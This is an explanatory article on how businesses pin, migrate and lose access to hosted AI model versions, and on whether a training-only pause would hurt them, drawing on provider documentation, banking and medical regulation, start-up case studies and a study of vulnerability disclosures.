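# How businesses use older AI model versions, and whether they depend on new ones

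## Model versions, pinning and a pause limited to training

Most companies that build on a large language model (a program, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that takes in text and produces text) use it over the internet and do not have their own copy. The provider runs the model on its own servers or a cloud company's. The customer's software sends requests through an API, a set format in which one program calls another, and the customer usually pays by the amount of text sent and received. Providers now release new models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, and withdraw old ones, so a company with a working product must repeatedly decide whether to move it to a newer model.

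Those decisions are relevant to AI policy. One way to slow AI development would be to halt the training of new frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and leave existing models in service. How much this would hurt businesses that use AI depends on whether they mainly need today's models to stay available and unchanged or better ones to keep coming out.

### Two ways to name a model

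Consider a retailer whose software sorts customers' emails. For each email the software asks a model for one word (refund, delivery or complaint), and ordinary code then forwards the email to the right team. Every request has to name a model. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, give an example of the same request with two different names, which in the Python programming language comes down to this:

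```
openai.chat.completions.create(model="gpt-4o", messages=messages)
openai.chat.completions.create(model="gpt-4o-2024-11-20", messages=messages)
```

The name in the first line is an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer version without any change in the customer's code. The name in the second line refers to one fixed model version, or snapshot, from November 20, 2024. Developers call it pinning when they write a snapshot's name into their software.

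Suppose the alias also points to the November release at first. The two lines then do the same thing until the provider releases a successor. If the retailer used the alias, the provider can redirect it to the new model without anyone at the retailer changing the code. The new model may sort the email better, but it may also reply "This looks like a refund request" where the old one replied "refund", which breaks the forwarding code because it expects a single word. Engineers use the term regression for a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. If the retailer pinned the November release, its code keeps using that model when the successor comes out. The retailer can test the successor on a few hundred old emails, rewrite its prompt (the instructions sent with each request) and change the model name in the code once the results look right. This process is called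 a migration, and until the retailer completes it, the retailer doesn't benefit from any improvements in the successor.

Aliases move in different ways. Google's *Model versions* defines an auto-updated alias as one that always points to the latest stable release. In 2025 Anthropic told customers in *The next generation of Claude Models* that its aliases typically moved within a week of a new snapshot, and that software in production (the software that real customers use) should name a specific version instead. OpenAI has sometimes left an alias pointing to an older version. A table that a developer posted in the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* shows gpt-4o pointing to the August 2024 release, although OpenAI also offered one from November. In that case, the two lines of code above would have called different versions. Another OpenAI alias, chat-latest, follows the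 model in the ChatGPT app. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company redirected it on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026, and recommends other models for production.

Many developers never pin model versions. Mahmoudi and colleagues ran a code scanner over 200 open-source Python projects that use language models and found unpinned model names in 72 of them (36%), with 2,472 alerts in total. They did not estimate how many cases the scanner missed. Unpinned calls are common in open-source code, but public projects are a poor guide to what companies run in private.

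OpenAI offered dated versions of the model behind ChatGPT from the day it opened the model's API, March 1, 2023, before the dispute over changing behaviour began. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists two names, gpt-3.5-turbo, which would always point to the version OpenAI recommended, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which was fixed to that day's release. In June, OpenAI announced that it would switch the generic names to new versions on June 27 and withdraw the March versions in September. On July 20, after feedback from customers, it extended access to the March versions until at least June 2024. In the same update, at the top of *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that a release that improves most measures can still do worse on some tasks. It gave this as its reason for letting customers pin versions, and promised not to make changes that would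 affect a pinned model's output. In a thread from that November, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, a developer claimed that OpenAI had continued to train and alter the dated versions after their release. This contradicts OpenAI's account, and a customer who sees only a model's outputs would have trouble checking which is right.

### Names without dates

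Dates have since begun to disappear from model names, which makes it harder to tell a fixed version from an alias. Anthropic dropped them with the Claude 4.6 generation, in early 2026. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each of the new names still maps to one snapshot. Anthropic does not update the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the configuration behind it, and any updated version gets a new name. The document ​describes reading a name such as claude-opus-4-6 as a moving alias as a common misconception. The confusion is understandable, because in the previous generation claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot.

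OpenAI has made a similar change with less explanation. The name gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, and the model's reference page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists gpt-5.6-sol as the only snapshot, with no dated version.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that the systems around a model can change while the weights do not, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Those systems include the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety and the logic that picks each next word. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images, which improved results on visual tasks but left the model names unchanged. OpenAI still advised customers who send images to run their tests again. This was good advice, since a customer may have written its prompts around the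 fault.

Google sometimes routes requests for a pinned model version to a different model. It released gemini-3.7-flash for general use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it deprecated that version and began to route all requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Companies that had pinned the older version were then using the newer one, whether or not they had tested it. Google has announced that from December 15, 2026, it will also route requests for Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model that became generally available only in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to the copy of its release notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Rerouting spares customers an outage, but they lose the stability they wanted from pinning.

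### What happens at retirement

Pinning lasts only as long as the provider keeps the version running. OpenAI sorts its models into three states. An active model works and has no announced shutdown date. A deprecated model still works, but the provider has announced when it will withdraw it. After shutdown, which most people in the field call retirement, the standard API no longer accepts requests for the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also has a "legacy" state, for a model that no longer gets updates and may be deprecated next. The time between announcement and retirement varies by provider and model.

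The model version pinned in the retailer's code, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, is already in the second state. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut the version down on January 14, 2027, and it recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement. If the retailer does nothing, its email sorting will stop that day. Using an alias does not always prevent this. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, and the undated name claude-opus-4-5 will stop working too.

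Failures of this kind happen in paid, working systems. In June 2026 a developer posted error logs on Google's forum, in the thread *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*. The developer's software extracted text from scanned pages and was meant to switch to other models when its main one failed. Two of those backups, gemini-2.0-flash and gemini-2.0-flash-lite, returned a "not found" error when the software tried them on June 18, because Google had shut them down on June 1.

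Ordinary software is easier to keep using after its maintainers stop supporting it. A company that uses a software library, a package of ready-made code, has its own copy. That copy keeps running, perhaps with security holes that nobody will fix, and the company can replace it when it likes. An open-weight model is similar, because users can download its parameters and run them on their own machines.

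OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper shows the difference between the two arrangements. OpenAI published it as open source in September 2022 and began selling access to a hosted copy, whisper-1, in March 2023. The hosted service closes on February 26, 2027. Businesses can keep using Whisper after that by running the open copy themselves, though OpenAI said when it launched the service that the model "can also be hard to run". Businesses that use GPT-4o don't have this option because OpenAI hasn't published a copy of that model.

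Customers without access to a model's weights have few ways to hold a version steady. One asked how an enterprise could do so in *Model Versioning and Stability in Enterprise Applications*, a post on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. Amazon and Google, which resell Claude models on their own platforms, set their own retirement dates, so a version can have a different lifespan there. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make those models publicly available again at some point, but for now customers cannot use a retired one. Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples, does not keep an OpenAI model available, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model.

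### A pause limited to training

A training-only pause halts the training of new frontier models but lets existing models stay in service, so inference (running a trained model to answer requests) would continue as before. The definition leaves open whether developers could continue post-training (further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, skills or knowledge), which would depend on the terms of the actual proposal.

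The retailer would notice no change during such a pause, provided that the model it uses stays available. A provider could still retire old versions during a pause, as it does now. However, Anthropic says that it currently retires models to ensure capacity for new releases, so a halt to new releases would presumably weaken its reason to retire old ones.

The retailer is only one kind of business, though, and two different losses are at stake. Service dependence is the loss a business would suffer if the models it now uses were switched off. Upgrade dependence is the loss it would suffer if its present models stayed available but no better ones arrived. A business can be high on both, low on both, or high on one and low on the other:

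| | Low upgrade dependence | High upgrade dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **High service dependence** | A retailer whose email sorting already works well enough | A firm that sells a coding assistant to customers who keep comparing it with its rivals |
| **Low service dependence** | An office where staff now and then polish a letter with a chatbot | An insurer that tried models on difficult claims, found too many errors and is waiting for better ones |

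These four examples are invented, but real companies also fit the top left cell. In *Clarification needed*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a company with gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 in production asked whether the announced shutdown also covered the alias gpt-5-mini. (OpenAI's schedule covers both.) The company used the model to classify items in large volumes at low cost. It wanted to keep the model and was worried because the replacement that OpenAI seemed to recommend, gpt-5.4-mini, was more expensive. Its upgrade dependence is probably low but not zero, since it would benefit from a new model that did the same work for less money.

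The insurer in the bottom right cell is in the opposite position. It would lose almost nothing if every current model disappeared tomorrow, but it would lose the whole benefit it is waiting for if no better model were ever released. A pause limited to training would therefore harm the insurer and not affect the classifying company.

The case for thinking that a pause of this kind would be cheap for businesses has three steps:

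1. Businesses stay on old versions. They pin their software to one release and move off it late, sometimes only after the provider has shut it down.
2. So they need stability more than they need improvement.
3. So a pause that leaves existing models running would cost them little.

Step 1 is a claim about behaviour, so the relevant records are those that show what customers do when a version approaches retirement and how quickly usage moves to a new model after its release. Both kinds of record can give different results depending on whether they count companies or spending. If the heaviest users move first, most companies could be on old versions while most of the spending goes to new ones.

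Step 2 is an inference from that behaviour to a need. A business may keep an old version because it is content with it, or because of switching costs, meaning everything it spends or risks to change models apart from the price of the new one. Measurements of what a migration takes and how often it causes regressions help distinguish these two reasons, as do the reasons businesses give for staying or moving.

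Whether step 3 holds depends on how long the pause lasts. A model knows nothing of events after its training, so a five-year pause would affect a company using it differently from a six-month one. Evidence on how fast a frozen model becomes less useful therefore helps in estimating how long step 3 could hold. The delays and withdrawals of 2026, when providers held back models that customers were expecting or pulled models they were already using, come closest to a direct test. Step 3 also has to cover businesses like the insurer, which do not appear in any record of who uses which version because they are not yet using one.

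## The case that businesses need stable models more than better ones

People hold this position for different reasons. An engineering team wants its product to keep behaving the same way. A bank that has tested one version of a model can vouch only for that version. Some researchers who study how technology spreads think that most firms are years away from making full use of the models they already have. Campaigners for a pause add that existing models would stay in service if the training of new ones stopped.

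In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published the campaigners' best-known text, an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They did not ask anyone to switch GPT-4 off. They looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would reap the rewards of existing systems while society adapted. They also wanted developers to make those systems more accurate and robust, so the pause would presumably have allowed some post-training.

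But the signatories offered no evidence about how businesses choose models. Better evidence comes from what companies ask of their suppliers and from the rules some companies must follow.

### GitHub's twelve-month guarantee

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many programmers store their code, sells a coding assistant named Copilot that lets developers switch between models from several companies. In the two plans for organisations, Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, an administrator first decides which models the developers may use. A cautious company reviews each model internally before its administrator enables it. The reviewers might check whether the model tends to write insecure code, or where the company's own code goes when Copilot sends it to the model. Until the company approves another model, its developers get the base model, which GitHub turns on by default for every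 organisation.

Such reviews are hard to sustain if models disappear soon after release. A company that needs three months to review a model gets nine months of use from one that lasts a year, but only three months from one that lasts six, and then it has to review a replacement.

On March 18, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced long-term support (LTS) for AI models, using a software term for a release that its maker promises to maintain for longer than usual. GitHub will keep each LTS model available to organisations for 12 months after the model's launch. It said it was doing this to give enterprises "the stability they need for internal security and safety reviews". The first LTS model is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which launched on February 5, 2026 and will remain available through February 4, 2027. The guarantee does not cover individual plans.

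GitHub also said, without giving a figure, that GPT-5.3-Codex had a high "code survival rate" among enterprise customers, which presumably means they kept much of the code it wrote.

GitHub adds in its documentation, *Base and long-term support (LTS) models*, that customers can build around an LTS model "without concern that it will be closing down unexpectedly". The documentation and the announcement differ on when the year of support begins. In the documentation, it begins on the day GitHub designates the model as LTS, which for GPT-5.3-Codex was six weeks after launch, but the published end date is based on the launch date.

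A company that began its review on the day of the announcement and finished three months later would have had about seven and a half months of guaranteed use left. The guarantee is also narrower than pinning, because GitHub promises that the model will stay available but does not promise, in either the announcement or the documentation, that its behaviour will stay the same.

In the same announcement, GitHub also said that GPT-5.3-Codex would replace GPT-4.1 as the base model. Customers had 60 days to upgrade the extensions that connect Copilot to their code editors. GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) confirmed that the switch took effect for all organisations on May 17. Each request to GPT-5.3-Codex counted as one "premium request" under Copilot's pricing, whereas requests to GPT-4.1 counted as zero. GitHub left GPT-4.1 enabled but planned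 to deprecate it when usage-based billing began on June 1.

GitHub has a product to sell, and it published no survey to support its description of what its customers want. But promising to keep one model running for a year limits what GitHub can do with that product, so it probably would not have made the promise unless large customers had been asking for something like it.

### Regulated firms and the version they tested

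A company in an unregulated business can decide how much testing is enough. Banks, medical device makers and drug manufacturers must also satisfy inspectors, and the evidence they collect applies to the model version they tested.

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide which card payment disputes to refund at once and which to send to an employee. It tests the model on 5,000 old disputes and finds that 50 of its refund recommendations are wrong. Many of these errors involve hotel bookings, so the bank sends all hotel disputes to employees. The provider then replaces the model with one that makes only 40 errors on the same disputes, but most of them involve subscriptions, for which the bank has no safeguard. The bank won't know this until it repeats the test, so a more accurate model that arrives without warning can leave it worse off, at least for a while.

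On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends that banks validate a model by checking its reliability and limits, generally before they first use it. An urgent business need can justify using a model earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. How often a bank validates the model afterwards depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The same principles apply to models a bank buys from a vendor, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

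This guidance supports the case for fixed models less than it first appears to. It replaces guidance from 2011, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new text contains no enforceable standards and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which includes GPT and Claude, because it is new and changing quickly. They still expect banks to determine suitable controls for such tools under their own risk management.

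The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with a framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers generative models and agents (systems in which a model carries out a multi-step task and can act on other software). The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of October 2026. Examiners are to pay more attention where a failure would do more harm. In one of the OCC's examples, a simple rules-based program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write internal drafts.

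The framework repeatedly addresses model changes. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the OCC recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if its behaviour later changes through model updates, new prompts or third-party modifications. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that vendors may change the model inside a product without a matching change in the bank's contract. The bank may not know whose model it is using. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a software vendor that builds its product on another company's model, with which the bank has no contract. The firm advises banks to test for changes in such models and to review whether their contracts entitle them to notice.

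The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But on September 11, 2026, the banking agencies proposed third-party guidance under which banks would remain liable for the actions of service providers that carry out regulated activities for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank in that position has good reason to want a pinned version, or at least a warning before the provider changes the model. Pinning would not solve the whole problem, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

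Makers of medical device software generally need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell it, and some later modifications require a new application. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), explains how a maker can agree on future changes with the agency in advance. The maker's original application includes a plan, which must describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effect on the device. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

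The maker of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain the model every year on images from newer scanners and release the result only if it finds at least as many bleeds as before. That update could go ahead under the plan. If the maker wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would probably need to apply again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers which modifications still require a new submission.

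A device maker that trains its own model can work this way because it decides when and how the model changes. A maker that rents a language model from OpenAI or Google doesn't know what the next version will be like, so it would struggle to describe the change in advance. It would therefore have to pin a version and treat each migration as a planned modification. The FDA's summary of its guidance refers to AI-enabled devices in general and doesn't mention generative AI. The guidance would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a hospital uses to draft staff rotas, because the chatbot is not a medical device.

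**Medicines.** European regulators have proposed the strictest of these rules, which would apply to medicine factories. *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, would also become part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. It covers AI in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials.

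The draft allows only static models, which do not keep learning while in use, to do such work. They must also be deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. Before using a model, a manufacturer must show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces, on test data that was not used to develop the model. After that, the manufacturer must document any change to the model, the surrounding system or even the physical objects in front of the camera, and consider whether the change calls for a new test. It must fully justify any decision not to retest. It also needs measures to detect unauthorised changes.

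A provider that redirected an alias would plainly create problems under these draft rules, but pinning would not make a language model acceptable for critical uses. The draft rules exclude generative AI from those uses altogether because its output can vary from one run to the next. They would allow it for less critical work, provided that qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

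The draft is not yet in force, and the exclusion may not survive. The consultation closed on October 7, 2025, and no final version had replaced the draft by August 2026, according to *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, which provides AI services to drug makers. A companion guide that IntuitionLabs updated on October 19, 2026 still calls the text a consultation draft. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed a blanket ban on language models and preferred rules based on the risk of each use.

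The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since asked experts how it could allow such models. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists questions for a workshop scheduled for June 30 and July 1, 2026, including some about guardrails, the checks around a model that are meant to catch its errors. These include how guardrails can remain effective when someone updates or retrains the underlying model, and how a manufacturer can keep track of changes when the model runs on a cloud company's computers. If the EMA allows language models in critical work, manufacturers will probably need fixed versions more than they do now.

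The rules for banks, devices and medicines all make an unannounced model change expensive, although only the OCC's framework addresses generative AI in detail, and it isn't binding. These rules support the claim that regulated firms need control over when a model changes, but they don't show that those firms are satisfied with the models they have. A firm that finds current language models too unreliable for regulated work may need a better model more than a stable one.

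### Gains still to come from existing models

Those who think businesses would lose little from a pause argue that companies are nowhere near getting everything they can out of today's models. If companies had already done so, stability would be worth little to them.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the technology in their work. They argue that diffusion is slow because firms must change their procedures, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They compare this with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners also rearranged the factory floor and the work itself. Neither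 author is campaigning for a pause, and both reject restricting AI to a few trusted actors. But if they are right about diffusion, a pause would harm businesses less in its early years than the gap between successive models suggests.

Suppose that today's models could do 100 of an insurer's office tasks well enough, that the insurer uses them for 20, and that its staff can reorganise ten more each year. The insurer could keep adding tasks for eight years without a new model. If new releases raised the number of suitable tasks to 150, it would still add only ten next year, because its staff couldn't reorganise more than that.

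This calculation assumes that the tasks are worth about the same and that a better model doesn't speed up the reorganisation. If the 50 new tasks were much more valuable, the insurer would want to do them first, and it would lose something from a pause straight away. A better model could also speed up the reorganisation, because a model that makes fewer errors needs less checking, and one that can navigate the insurer's old software needs less help from engineers. If such improvements let the staff reorganise 20 tasks a year instead of ten, the insurer depends on upgrades even though it still doesn't use most of what today's models can do.

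Surveys of companies could test part of this argument. If model quality were the main obstacle, we would expect the share of firms reporting that AI affected their profits to rise at least a little after developers released much stronger models. If that share instead stayed the same two years running, despite such releases in between, the result would count in favour of slow diffusion.

A survey that asks only whether a firm sees any effect would not settle the matter, because it would not detect a doubling of a firm's gains. It also could not distinguish a firm that has not yet used a capable model from one that tried the model and found that it failed at the work that mattered.

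A rise in the number of companies using agents would be even harder to interpret. Some might have spent the year learning to use models they already had, while others might have waited until newer models made agents reliable enough. A training-only pause would have held back only the second group, but a survey that counted only users of agents would not distinguish between the two.

### The upgrade at the end of the guarantee

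GitHub's guarantee also gives a reason to doubt this position. It keeps GPT-5.3-Codex available for a year, but a customer that cared only about stability would want the model for as long as its software worked, or would have asked GitHub to leave GPT-4.1 in place. GitHub's announcement also encouraged organisations to start using the latest models, and it automatically gave a newer default to companies that had not approved any alternative, which were presumably among the slowest to review anything. This suggests that GitHub's customers want to upgrade on a predictable schedule, with enough time for a review before each move. The FDA similarly describes its change plans as a way to support repeated improvement of devices while keeping them safe, and a manufacturer that never intended to improve its model would have no use for one.

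Supporters of this position can reply that customers didn't choose the twelve months. Providers retire models, and Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones. A company that knows its model will be retired needs an orderly way to move to the next one, whether or not the next one is better. During a training-only pause, OpenAI and GitHub could extend the guarantee on GPT-5.3-Codex beyond February 2027, and a company that had already approved the model could skip a review. The business that wanted to keep gpt-5-mini for cheap, high-volume classification would presumably welcome such an extension, as would other developers who complain when a provider retires a model they rely on.

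Those who argue that businesses need stability more than improvement can also point to companies' reviews of new models. A company that spends three months checking a model its rivals already use has decided that it can do without the improvement for that long. This is a fair point about short delays, but it doesn't show whether the same company would accept a three-year wait.

The reply is convincing for companies that upgrade because they have to, but it does not explain why an administrator would approve a newer model while the LTS model is still available. Copilot lets an organisation have both, so data on how many organisations add newer models, and how much work they move to them, would help to distinguish a need for stability from a need for improvement. GitHub's announcements about long-term support do not include those numbers.

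## The case that businesses depend on continued improvement

An administrator who enables a newer model in Copilot while the guaranteed one still works presumably expects some benefit from it. Some people, most of whom have something to sell, think this expectation is central to how businesses use AI, and that a halt to new models would hurt businesses even if every current model kept running.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, advises founders to design for models that don't exist yet, though his employer has a commercial interest in selling new ones. Eric Simons runs StackBlitz, a start-up that rents its models from other companies, and says a single Anthropic release made his main product possible. Smaller developers such as Cohere fear that a freeze would leave them permanently behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox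 browser, want better models so they can find security flaws before attackers do.

People who argue that businesses depend on continued improvement give four reasons: some products don't work until a better model arrives, rivals upgrade, attackers get better tools, and firms have already planned around future models. A pause that bound every developer would affect each of these reasons differently.

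### Products that need a better model

StackBlitz spent seven years on technology that lets programmers run their tools inside a web browser, but few people would pay for it. In a conference talk summarised on AI Engineer's site, Victoria Melnikova said that revenue was practically zero in December 2023 and that the board gave Simons until the end of 2024 to show real progress.

In early 2024 StackBlitz tried to build a tool that would write a whole web application from a description in plain English. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months*, Simons said that the best models of the time could not write code accurately and quickly enough without a lot of extra software to feed them relevant material, and that this software caused its own problems. StackBlitz shelved the idea. According to Growth Unhinged's *How Bolt.new hit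 $40M ARR in 5 months*, Simons got access to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, went back to the prototype by July 1, and had a product ready three months later.

The product was Bolt.new. Simons said, in remarks quoted in Founderboat's *Bolt.new / Stackblitz* (2025), that its annual recurring revenue (what a year of subscriptions would bring in at the current rate) rose from $0.7 million to $20.7 million in about two months. Growth Unhinged reports that it was $40 million after five months.

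A modest improvement in a model can have an effect this large because errors compound. Suppose an application takes 20 steps to build and a mistake at any step spoils it. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a working application is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. A programmer can repair the failures, but many of Bolt's users had never written software, so a broken application was worthless to them.

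Simons calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the enabling technology that made this product possible, period" in Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz*. But the model was not enough by itself. Any competitor could pay to use the same model, and Simons also credits the browser technology, which spared beginners from setting up a programming environment. The figures come from the company and measure sales, not reliability.

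A more direct measure is how often people accept the work of Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. Devin submits its work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that the code's owner can accept (merge) or reject. Cognition claims that customers merge about 67% of these, up from about 34%, according to the software review site G2. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' activity on public GitHub projects, counted 63,599 Devin pull requests over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, of which 38,374 (60.3%) were merged, so the 67% figure is at least plausible.

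It is much less clear how much of the rise came from better models, because Cognition kept changing the software around them. When Cognition rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported a 12% improvement on its own tests and kept the old version available for users who preferred it. Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer* advertises a 3.5-fold increase in merged pull requests per week after Cognition adopted Claude Sonnet 3.6, but that number would also rise if Devin had more customers.

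Not every product has a threshold. Intercom's Fin, an agent that answers customers' support questions, resolved about 25% of conversations when it started and later 56%, according to the newsletter writer Kyle Poyar. Between those points, Intercom reported 41% in *Fin, the breakthrough AI agent for customer service, keeps getting better* and, after moving to Anthropic's Claude, 51% in *Fin 2*. New models presumably helped, but Poyar also reports that Intercom worked for each percentage point through constant A/B tests, which compare results from customers given different versions. An agent that resolves a quarter of conversations is already useful if employees can take the rest. Thresholds are probably sharpest where a failure is expensive or the user can't fix it.

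Intercom has since trained its own model for this work. Franzen reports in *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0* that, by the company's figures, the model resolves 73.1% of conversations, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The headline describes the model as post-trained, so businesses could still develop models this way during a pause that allowed post-training.

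The threshold argument still holds if a pause applies to everyone, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. If developers had stopped training new models in January 2024, StackBlitz would have had no Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might well have missed its board's deadline. More engineering can partly substitute for a better model. According to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on an interview with Cherny, he describes a constant choice between work that extends a model's capability by perhaps 10–20% in some area and waiting for the next model. During a pause, a product that fell short by 10% might still reach the market, but one that fell short by half probably would not.

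We can't estimate from success stories like Bolt's how many products today still need a better model to work. Nobody counts the prototypes that companies have shelved, and some of those would fail even with a much better model because nobody wants to buy them.

### Rivals that upgrade

A product can lose customers without getting worse if a competitor's product improves. Suppose two companies sell coding assistants that each complete 70 out of 100 typical tasks, and one company adopts a new model that raises its assistant's total to 80. The other company's customers now have a reason to leave, even though their assistant works as well as it did when they signed up.

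How many customers leave depends on how easily they can switch. Asplund reports in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding* that Bolt's hobbyist users had almost no switching costs and left quickly. StackBlitz, which makes Bolt, responded by concentrating on companies' product and engineering teams. Vendors also advertise new models as soon as they have them, which puts pressure on competitors that don't offer them. On June 30, 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that two Devin products now offered Claude Sonnet 5, which had beaten the larger Opus 4.8 on Cognition's own benchmark. For the first two months, it would also use roughly 30% less of a customer's allowance than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

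This argument becomes much weaker if no rival can upgrade. Both companies in the example would stay at 70 tasks, so neither would lose customers because the other had a better model. Their customers would miss out on the ten extra tasks, but that loss would not come from competition. Some competition over models would continue, because companies on older versions could still move to the best existing one.

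Competitive pressure is therefore a better argument against pausing alone than against pausing together. Senior employees of several AI developers made a similar point in a July 2026 statement, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is now evidence in a lawsuit, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

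Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit on September 18. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. This makes sense for customers, who can switch if one provider slows down but have nowhere better to go if all of them do. The plaintiffs are consumers and their claim is only an allegation, but a business with a subscription could make the same complaint.

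Smaller developers worry instead about how a freeze would affect competition. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst says that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market after an industry-wide freeze.

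Whether he is right depends on what the pause forbids. If it stops all training of large models, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind for as long as the pause lasts. If it only forbids models more capable than the current best, the institute can catch up and the leaders lose their advantage. Businesses that buy AI would do better under this second kind of pause, because they could choose among more suppliers of roughly equal quality.

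### Defenders and attackers

Security teams compete with attackers who ignore rules. A model that helps a company find and fix a flaw in its software can also help an attacker find that flaw.

The best evidence of what a new model adds comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the flaws that 13 of these companies disclosed with those of 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from access. Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 a month each. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported to them.

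The Chinese firms also had AI tools, including DeepSeek's models, but weaker ones. The comparison therefore measures the gain from using a better model instead of a worse one, which is the difference that matters for upgrade dependence. However, it may overstate what a typical Western company would lose. Mosk also compared the 13 with 26 large non-Chinese firms, and the gain there was only about 40%, according to a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. But Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations at launch, and if some of the 26 were among them, 40% is too low.

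More disclosures don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. The share of the 13 companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4% before the launch, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Disclosing more flaws lowers the share even if attackers exploit just as many. For example, 14 exploited flaws are 1.4% of 1,000 disclosed flaws but about 0.6% of 2,200. The decline was largest for flaws that attackers were already using on the day of disclosure. Mosk considers the decline consistent with defenders getting to flaws before attackers do. That may be right, but the study can't show whether users installed the fixes.

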